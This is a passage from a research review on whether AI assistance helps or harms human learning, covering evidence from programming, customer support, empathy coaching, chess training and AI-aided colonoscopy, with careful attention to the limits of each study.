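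The assistant saved little time. People who had it took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. The time limit may hide part of the saving, since four people without AI didn't finish the second exercise, while everyone with AI did. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users were significantly faster and the gap on the quiz was even larger. But some people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment.

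### What an error in Trio teaches

The table shows the median number of errors per person, with the range for the middle half of each group in brackets.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First exercise | 0 (0–2) | 2 (0.5–3) |
| Second exercise | 0 (0–1) | 2 (0.5–2) |
| Both | 1 (0–3) | 3 (2–5) |

Twelve people finished both exercises without a single error, and ten of them had the assistant.

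The most common errors were unrelated to Trio and usually came from mistyped names, which take seconds to fix and teach little. Other errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people without the assistant ran into many more of these.

One function in the exercises had to wait 2.1 seconds and then print a greeting. Suppose a programmer writes:

```
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
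    print("Hello World!")
```

The greeting appears immediately, and Python prints a warning that the coroutine "sleep" was never awaited. She is used to functions that run when she writes their name followed by brackets. But `trio.sleep(2.1)` only creates a coroutine, an object representing work still to be done. To run it, she has to write `await trio.sleep(2.1)`, which pauses her function for 2.1 seconds and lets other functions run meanwhile.

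The same idea explains another error people ran into. To run her function alongside others, she might write `nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello())`, where the nursery is Trio's container for tasks that run together. Python raises a TypeError because the inner brackets create a coroutine, but Trio needs the function itself. The correct version is `nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello)`.

If the assistant writes these lines, they work the first time. She can see `await` in the code, but because the assistant gave her the answer, she never finds out what happens without it.

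The quiz covered what `await` does and how to handle a coroutine that was never awaited, so someone who had just fixed that error had practised for the quiz. This makes the quiz a good test of whether people learn from such errors, but it may exaggerate how much more they knew about Trio in general.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it. The group names in the table are Shen and Tamkin's.

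| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
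| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

Twelve people used one of the three low-scoring patterns and averaged about 33%. The other twelve averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. The AI group's lower average therefore came entirely from the first twelve.

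The seven people who asked only conceptual questions ran into many errors and fixed them without the assistant's help. They scored about the same as people without AI and were among the fastest. This fits the view that people learn by fixing errors, and that an assistant does no harm if it leaves the errors to them.

The four people who had the assistant debug their code did worst, even though they encountered errors. Seeing an error may not help people much if they pass it straight to an assistant. Among everyone who had the assistant, people who devoted a larger share of their questions to debugging tended to score lower (r = −0.41, p = 0.043). But the people who understood Trio least would also have needed the most help with debugging.

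The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions got the highest scores. They probably ran into few errors, since the assistant could produce correct solutions, so their scores suggest that people can also learn from explanations. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two people.

Typing the assistant's code out by hand did not seem to help. The nine people who did so scored about the same as the nine who pasted it. Editing misspelled words seemed to help people in Fleming's experiments, but they had to find the difference between two spellings, whereas a programmer can copy `await` correctly without thinking about what it does.

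### Did meeting fewer errors cause the lower scores?

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to work with or without access to the assistant, so the experiment gives good evidence that access lowered scores on this quiz. But they did not randomly assign how many errors people met. The assistant also reduced the time people spent writing code, and it may have made them read less carefully. One participant admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

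Scores by question type give the error explanation some support. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding faults and smallest on questions about reading code. People with the assistant still had code to read, but they had fewer faults to find. However, the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and with 14 questions divided among three types, there were only a handful of each. Anthropic hypothesizes that people improved their debugging by resolving errors.

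Comparing each person's error count with their quiz score would not show whether errors help people learn, because weaker programmers make more errors. Similarly, the recordings show that within each group, people who spent longer actively coding scored lower, which Shen and Tamkin explain by saying that experienced programmers needed less time. Comparisons between the six patterns have the same weakness because, as Fan points out, people chose which pattern to follow.

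*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a preregistered trial that comes closer to isolating the value of running one's own code. Fifty-four learners used an ordinary chatbot, a tutor that would not give complete solutions, or a tutor with the same restriction and a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. Those with the workbench improved most, whether they started with low or high scores. The workbench gave them both more practice and more chances to find their errors, so this trial also cannot separate the effects of the two.

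A better test would give everyone the same assistant and vary how many errors they encountered. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could do this. Students in an introductory programming course wrote prompts that a model turned into code. If the code was correct, the tool tried to replace it with a version that ran but contained a small bug, which the student had to fix. Across 2,636 sessions, the 917 students edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed.

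Many students said working with planted bugs had given them useful practice in reviewing and debugging code. But everyone worked with planted bugs, so there was no comparison group, and the study did not test their skill without AI. Researchers could plant bugs for a random half of a class and then test everyone on unfamiliar code.

### Whether the gap lasts and whether people can find bugs

Shen and Tamkin's quiz came minutes after the exercises, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) tested students immediately after the exercises and again two days later. The 55 computer science students completed three short exercises in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%. Immediately afterwards,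 they scored 41% on questions about the exercises, compared with 53% for the other students. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

The gap therefore lasted, but both groups had answered the same questions on the first day, which probably helped them remember the material. The students without ChatGPT had also worked longer, for about 24 minutes compared with 16 for those who used it. In an earlier trial described by Bergh and colleagues, AI improved beginners' Python coding but had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

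Finding a bug in a program is also a different task from answering a quiz, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested it directly. Thirty-five students, academics and developers each wrote one short piece of Java alone and produced another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted bugs in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them without help.

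| Code | Bugs found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

After allowing for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimated that people needed 32.5 seconds per bug in code they had written alone and 41.6 seconds in code they had produced with AI (p = 0.043). They needed 87.2 seconds in code they had not seen before. People who worked with the assistant thus understood the code fairly well, though less well than when they wrote it themselves. With the assistant, they also spent about ten minutes less programming and only half a minute more searching for bugs, though they missed more of them.

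In interviews, five participants said that making errors while programming had shown them where to look for bugs later. Many also relied on memory. They said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code produced with AI. Remembering the original doesn't help with a program that somebody else, or an AI system, has written.

Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller experiments from 2026 with less discouraging results. In one, 15 people worked on existing programs faster with GitHub Copilot but understood them no better. In the other, which had 21 participants, those with AI and those without showed no major difference in understanding. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

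### Agents that edit the code

People using GPT-4o in a chat window had to do more themselves than users of many current tools. A coding agent can edit files directly, run the program and fix its own errors before the user sees them. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. The company expects agents to affect learning more than the chat assistant did, though its experiment could not test this.

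In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that could not see the code and gave only short, generic examples. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, and afterwards had to add features to it with only the chatbot to help.

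The agent's users produced a better first version in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They had trouble recognising parts of their own code and explaining what those parts were for. But they did about as well as the chatbot group when asked how the page would behave if the code changed, which a reviewer often needs to know.

The two groups also did about equally well at adding features. Balepur and colleagues argue that the agent's users had better code to start from, which made up for understanding it less. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot's users did better. But the adjusted comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups, because the quality of the first version depended on which tool people had. The adjustment also removes an advantage that the agent's users would have in practice, since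 they would keep the better code.

How carefully people reviewed the agent's changes may also matter. The seven who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by sending another request averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming test, so they may just have been better programmers.

This agent still left errors for people to find, and some people noticed a fault in the game and asked the agent to fix it. An agent that also tested the game could have removed those faults before anyone saw them. The experiment does not show how much less people would learn from working with such an agent.

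There is little evidence about what happens over years. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested they relied on AI improved less if they seemed to use it instead of practising, but not if they seemed to use it alongside practice. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that people who were already losing interest handed more of the work to AI.

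### Consultants doing data science

Shen and Tamkin's participants were programmers learning something close to what they already knew. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with people attempting work well outside their training. They were consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and most had no coding experience. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training on it. The other got training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

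Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks in coding, statistics and prediction. The tasks were too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone, so people had to contribute at several steps. The researchers scored the results against the work of professional data scientists who did not use AI. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 on prediction. ChatGPT users who already had some coding skills did as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics.

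Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the consultants who had used it knew more. The researchers call ChatGPT an "exoskeleton" because it let people do work that they could not do once they no longer had it.

The consultants showed no measurable gain, but unlike the programmers, they did no worse than the comparison group. One possible reason is that people without coding experience learn little data science in three hours whatever help they have, so ChatGPT had less learning to displace. A beginner may be baffled by a warning about an unawaited coroutine that a programmer could work out. ChatGPT's users also had to stay involved in the tasks because it could not complete them alone.

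The sample is hard to interpret because the trial began with 986 consultants, the headline figure is 573, and only 487 submitted work for scoring. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the comparison could be misleading.

The researchers also asked consultants to predict which problems ChatGPT could solve. Those who had worked with it made worse predictions than those who had not, and overestimated what it could do, even though they had spent hours on tasks it could not do alone. A consultant who can't check a statistical analysis herself needs to know when to ask a data scientist to look at it, and using ChatGPT seems to have made people worse at judging that.

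## Customer support, conversation practice and chess: when AI help taught people

The consultants in the last trial showed no sign of having learned data science from a few hours with ChatGPT. Customer-support workers who used an AI assistant for months seem to have learned more, because when it broke down they still worked faster than they had before they started using it. People also got better at comforting someone in distress, and at chess, after practising with software that judged their attempts. In most of these cases, people could still discover their mistakes because they either tried the task before the software responded or could compare its suggestion with what they would have done.

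### Support agents and the hours when the assistant failed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses. The study covers the rollout of an assistant built on GPT-3, which 1,636 of the agents got from late 2020 onward. Its supplier had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies that only the agents could see, and they could send, edit or ignore them. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

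Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the researchers compared changes in each agent's work with changes among agents who did not yet have it, and adjusted for experience. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth got no measurable benefit, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that others took eight to ten months to reach.

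Those figures measure how agents performed with the assistant. To find out what agents could do alone, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the software stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. Outages are a reasonable way to check this because they remove the help without warning and for reasons unrelated to any agent's performance, such as an engineer running a test that crashed the system. If agents had only relied on the assistant without learning from it, their chats during outages should have been as long as they were before it was introduced, or longer if agents had lost skill.

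When the AI assistant had outages, support agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. Agents who lost it after one month were barely faster than before, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster, even after months of access.

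The test has several weaknesses. The researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, and a short chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, and it would be odd if agents were really faster without it. The chats during outages may have been easier. Some outages also affected only some agents, so a few chats counted as unaided may have had help.

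Experience alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, since agents who ignored the suggestions gained experience too. But agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who followed it may have been more eager to learn. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, calls the outage evidence suggestive, which seems fair. Outages lasting a few hours are also weak evidence about whether experts slowly lose skills they have stopped using.

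If the result holds, copying helped these agents but seems to have harmed the Turkish students who copied from a chatbot. One likely reason is that support questions repeat. Half of all chats were about payroll and taxes or account access. An agent who learns to ask about caps lock when a customer can't log in can ask the next customer too, but the answer to one fraction problem is useless for another. Agents also saw how customers reacted to each reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is how agents learned, though they did not test it.

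The agents had also received little useful feedback before they had the assistant. Managers met with each of them once a week, could review only a few chats, and often just told them to work faster. An assistant that shows a better reply during the chat is a large improvement on that, but it might add less for people who have a good coach.

A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar split between weak and strong agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that suggested replies made agents faster and raised customers' ratings of the lowest-rated agents, but lowered ratings of the highest-rated ones. The experiment did not test what agents had learned.

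### Practising a difficult conversation

In most of the tools described so far, the software does some of the person's work. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which the person did all the work and the AI judged it. In a preregistered trial, 968 American adults each held three four-minute text conversations with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. The participants had to offer support in their own words.

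After the first and second conversations, one group got written feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Someone who had written "You just need to move on" might learn that this was unwanted advice, and that she could ask what had been hardest so far. A second group watched two videos, each under a minute long, of a human expert explaining the same principles. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Nobody had the coach's help during a conversation, so the later conversations tested how well people did on their own.

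A language model scored every conversation on six behaviours, including acknowledging feelings, asking for more and holding back advice. The table compares scores from the first conversation with the average of the next two. People count as clearly improved if their score rose by more than measurement error could explain.

| Between conversations | Gain in overall score, in standard deviations | Clearly improved |
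|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The gain of 0.98 is for all six behaviours combined. The coach's effect on single behaviours ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. The combined gain was 2.9 points, and scores in the first conversation had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so by that measure the gain was about 0.7 standard deviations.

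The coach and the scoring system used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same six principles, so people might have learned to score well without becoming more empathic. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. When the gap in scores was large, these people usually chose the higher-scoring conversation. The researchers say that an observer would prefer a coached person's later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve gives about 58% for a gap of 2.9 points. The improvement therefore seems real, though harder for people to notice than the two-thirds figure suggests. People improved within a single session of about 20 minutes, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted or carried over to conversations with friends.

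The coach had a lot to teach because people could not see their own errors. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person's pain, but the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. People's ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their scores. Friends rarely complain about unwanted advice, so people can practise this skill for years with hardly any feedback on their mistakes. An assistant that rewrote their messages before they were sent might have made the replies kinder, but it would have given people no more reason to doubt themselves.

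General instruction from the videos reduced advice-giving by 0.56 standard deviations, about as much as the coach did (0.57). People can apparently follow a rule against giving advice once they have heard it, but they needed comments on their own messages to make as much progress at drawing the other person out or showing that they had understood.

### Feedback that students don't act on

An AI coach can only help people who use its comments. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) followed 329 students for a semester in a university course on design and programming. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI system commented on each draft. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive one of three kinds of comment.

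Directive feedback identified a fault and explained how to fix it. For a multiple-choice question about web design, it included replacement wording for a wrong option that was too easy to rule out. Reflective feedback (the researchers call it metacognitive) consisted of questions, such as whether all the wrong options belonged to the same category, and left students to decide what to change. Hybrid feedback combined instructions with questions.

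Students revised 21.1% of their drafts after directive feedback, 12.1% after reflective feedback and 27.5% after hybrid feedback. The rate for reflective feedback was significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between directive and hybrid feedback could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). The finished materials were about equally good in all three groups, perhaps because most drafts were already good.

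Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students thought about the reflective questions and chose not to change their work. Those students may equally have read the questions and moved on. The trial did not test how students performed without the AI, so it can't show which kind of feedback taught them more. It shows that students left most drafts unchanged with either kind, and that a question without a suggestion was the easiest to ignore.

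### A button that shows the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what happens when people who want to learn can get the answer at any time. The Bastanis had also worked on the Turkish mathematics experiment. The three researchers recruited more than 200 chess club members for 12 weeks of training. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the members had all trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

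In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis describes software in which everyone played against a chess program set to their own level. At critical positions, an alert signaled that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, the software either confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. Like the intelligent-novice tutor for spreadsheets, it let players make a mistake before correcting it. Half the players, chosen at random, could also press a button at any time to reveal the best move.

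Over the 12 weeks, chess players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained in tests some weeks after training ended.

Players with the button did better in the training games at first, but the others gradually caught up. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and about 11 times by the last. Pressing it did little harm in positions that were very easy for the player or far too hard. The harm came from pressing it in positions that players could have solved with some effort, where they would have learned either by finding the move or by missing it and seeing why.

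Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made success feel less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games played, this would cut a 64% gain to about 49%. By this rough calculation, less practice accounts for a little under half of the gap, and learning less in each game accounts for the rest.

Both beginners and advanced players relied on the button too much. The button reduced learning much less for more motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Players overused the button even though they told the researchers that doing so would hurt their learning. Glessmer reports that when asked what they would want in future training, 40% of those with the button chose to have no tips at all.

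This is some of the best evidence in the report that giving people answers harms learning, because the groups differed by a single button, the training lasted for months, and the researchers tested people without help. But the button let players decide when to get help and also gave them the answer, while the automatic alerts only prompted them to look. The researchers conclude that software should control the timing. To establish that, they would need a group that was shown moves at times the software chose.

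The experiment also had no randomly chosen group that trained without alerts. Both groups learned more than club members who did not take part, but people who sign up for 12 weeks of training are probably keener, so it is unclear whether the alerts taught players more than games alone would have. The guarded mathematics tutor, which also asked for an attempt first, seems to have taught students no more than a textbook did.

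### When people may choose their help

People rarely use some kinds of help that are available on request. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), students drafting study materials could ask an AI system for help, but they didn't use it for 99% of drafts. Students in one of the LISP experiments also rarely asked the tutor to check their code.

The difference may be in how much effort the help requires. Pressing the chess button saves a player from thinking, while asking for comments on a draft usually creates more work. If so, learners who choose for themselves will get too many answers and too little feedback. A designer could make feedback automatic and answers harder to get. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second wait before a hint, or a limit on the number of requests per session, although the chess experiment tested neither.

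Several AI companies now offer learning modes meant to guide students instead of answering at once. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no published test of whether any of them helps people learn. A student can also usually switch to the ordinary assistant, which leaves her in much the same position as a chess player with the button.

### Naming the move or directing attention

A second chess experiment kept the software in control of when help appeared and varied only what the help revealed. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. At certain critical moments, the software named the best move in some games, said only that the moment was important in others, and gave no help in the rest.

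Players made the best decision when they were told which move to make, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. When they were only alerted that a good move existed, they improved less on that move but played better afterwards. Over the whole experiment, both kinds of help were better than none. An alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players gained less from alerts, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if you can't find it.

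Poulidis and colleagues think that players stopped thinking hard once the software had given them a move. The move may instead have led to a position they didn't understand because they hadn't worked out the plan behind it. RM had the same problem with the LISP tutor, typing what it suggested without knowing why. The experiment measured later moves in the same game, not lasting skill, so it supports the first chess experiment but doesn't repeat its test.

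Even strong chess players can learn from a machine's better moves if they get to study them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters solved chess puzzles before and after learning ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, so it shows only that such learning is possible.

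### Advice that carries over to a new task

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, in *Precise or Broad*, offer a model of why telling people exactly what to do can leave them unprepared. A shop manager might get precise advice, such as how many units to order, or a broad rule, such as to hold more stock when running out is costly. In the model, the chance of making the best choice with advice is

*α* + *β* × effort,

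where *α* is what the advice achieves for someone who makes no effort and *β* is how much effort adds. Precise advice has a higher *α*. Broad advice has a higher *β*, so people have more reason to think about it.

People then face a second task without advice. It differs from the first by *δ*, which ranges from 0 (the same task) to 1 (unrelated). What they got without effort carries over in proportion to (1 − *δ*)², and what they worked out in proportion to 1 − *δ*, which shrinks more slowly. The table gives the chance of the best choice, using Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's illustrative values (*α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1 for precise advice, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.6 for broad advice). Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the two stages use different formulas.

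| Situation | After precise advice | After broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| First task, with advice | 50.5% | 48% |
| Same task, no advice (*δ* = 0) | 73% | 70% |
| Partly different task (*δ* = 0.5) | 34% | 37% |
| Unrelated task (*δ* = 1) | 24.5% | 24.5% |

Broad advice does better only in the third row. If nothing has changed, people can repeat what they were told. Neither kind of advice helps once everything has changed. The result depends heavily on assuming that understanding carries over better than instructions do, so the model can't prove that it does.

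Two online experiments give the idea some support. People planned an electric car's charging stops along a route with unpredictable traffic, first with advice and later without it. Precise advice helped most while it was available. Broad advice could leave people better off after it was removed, if the new route was substantially but not completely different. People who supervise automated systems are often in that position, because they have to step in when conditions have changed and the system's usual answer no longer fits.

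## Colonoscopy with AI that points out polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and draws it back, searching the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so doctors usually remove them. AI software can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Many of the doctors who use it had performed thousands of colonoscopies before it arrived, so, unlike students learning fractions, they already have a skill that they could lose.

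When a small, flat polyp comes into view, the software may draw a box around it before the doctor has had a chance to miss it. She removes the polyp but can't know whether she would have noticed it a second later or moved on, so she gets no error signal. If she had already looked at the spot and dismissed it, the box would be a flagged correction. That case is probably rarer, because the software is quick. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) found in an eye-tracking experiment that the software detected polyps faster than people did.

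Doctors who work without AI get little feedback on their misses either. Nothing on the screen marks a polyp they overlook, and it may be found only years later, as a cancer. Researchers can estimate how many polyps doctors miss by having them examine the same patient twice in a row. In the trial reported in *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, experts examined 240 patients this way and missed about a fifth of the adenomas the first time, with or without AI.

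Hospitals can't examine everyone twice, so they judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But men and older people have more adenomas, so a lower rate can mean that a doctor is searching less well or that she is seeing fewer of these patients.

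### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

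| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a 28.4% chance to about 21.5%. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

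The trial's random assignment of days does not help with this comparison, because every colonoscopy in the first row came before every one in the second, and other things changed in between. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. Their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, though, since the study did not count the screening work that had stopped.

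A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, and the researchers adjusted for both differences. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in 37% of cases, and patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

The detection rate on days with AI also raises doubts. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials and estimated that ENDO-AID, the system these centres used, raises detection by a relative 26%. If the patients and the way the doctors searched had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance.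 Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because using it weakens doctors' performance in the unaided procedures used for comparison. A change in the patients would explain the figures just as well, because it would lower detection with and without AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand fell the most. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a lower rate in the next. But regression can't explain the overall fall, because the researchers did not choose the centres for their high rates.

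In a reply to letters about the study, three of its authors described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Thirteen doctors in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed from the start to look for such effects. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more than 1,000.

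The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp she judged 5 millimetres or larger. They did not use the adenoma detection rate, which requires a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. Three of them did worse after using the AI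 than before, and three did better.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither learning nor deskilling, but the trial was too small to rule out moderate amounts of either. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the true change could range from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. For the less experienced doctors, it could range from a fall of 5 points to a rise of nearly 7. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

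Also, no group worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and one might have expected them to improve in that time. Their flat results could therefore be a sign of some never-skilling, like that of the programmers who learned Trio with an assistant. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little room to improve.

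### Trainees who learned with the boxes

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new doctors at one Polish centre. Three had trained with AI and three without it, and all had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The comparison covered each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all performed without AI.

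Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% compared with 7.1%), which are flat and easy to overlook. They searched for about a minute longer, although search times were missing for 38% of patients. The groups found advanced adenomas about equally often.

Orzeszko and colleagues think the boxes worked as feedback. A trainee who has to check each alert may learn to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, and even false alarms may keep her attentive. Unlike an experienced doctor working alone, she also had a supervisor in the room who could tell her whether a box was right and whether she had been about to miss something.

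This study is smaller than its 6,000 patients suggest because only six doctors took part, and they were not randomly assigned to a kind of training. Detection rates vary widely among doctors, ranging from 14% to 36% among trainees in research cited by Orzeszko and colleagues. If doctors' true rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average rates of two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least 5 points about a fifth of the time. The result is encouraging, but the AI-trained group may have included better doctors, or doctors with better teachers.

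### Why the results might differ

The experienced Norwegian doctors did not get measurably worse, and the less experienced ones did not keep a measurable gain. These results don't support the simplest way to reconcile the studies, which is that beginners might learn from the boxes where to look, while experts, who already know, might relax.

A Japanese study fits this explanation even less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms and followed its doctors for three years. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, whereas in Poland rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. The editorial *Long-term learning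 and not deskilling* points out that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. Doctors may also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to the AI.

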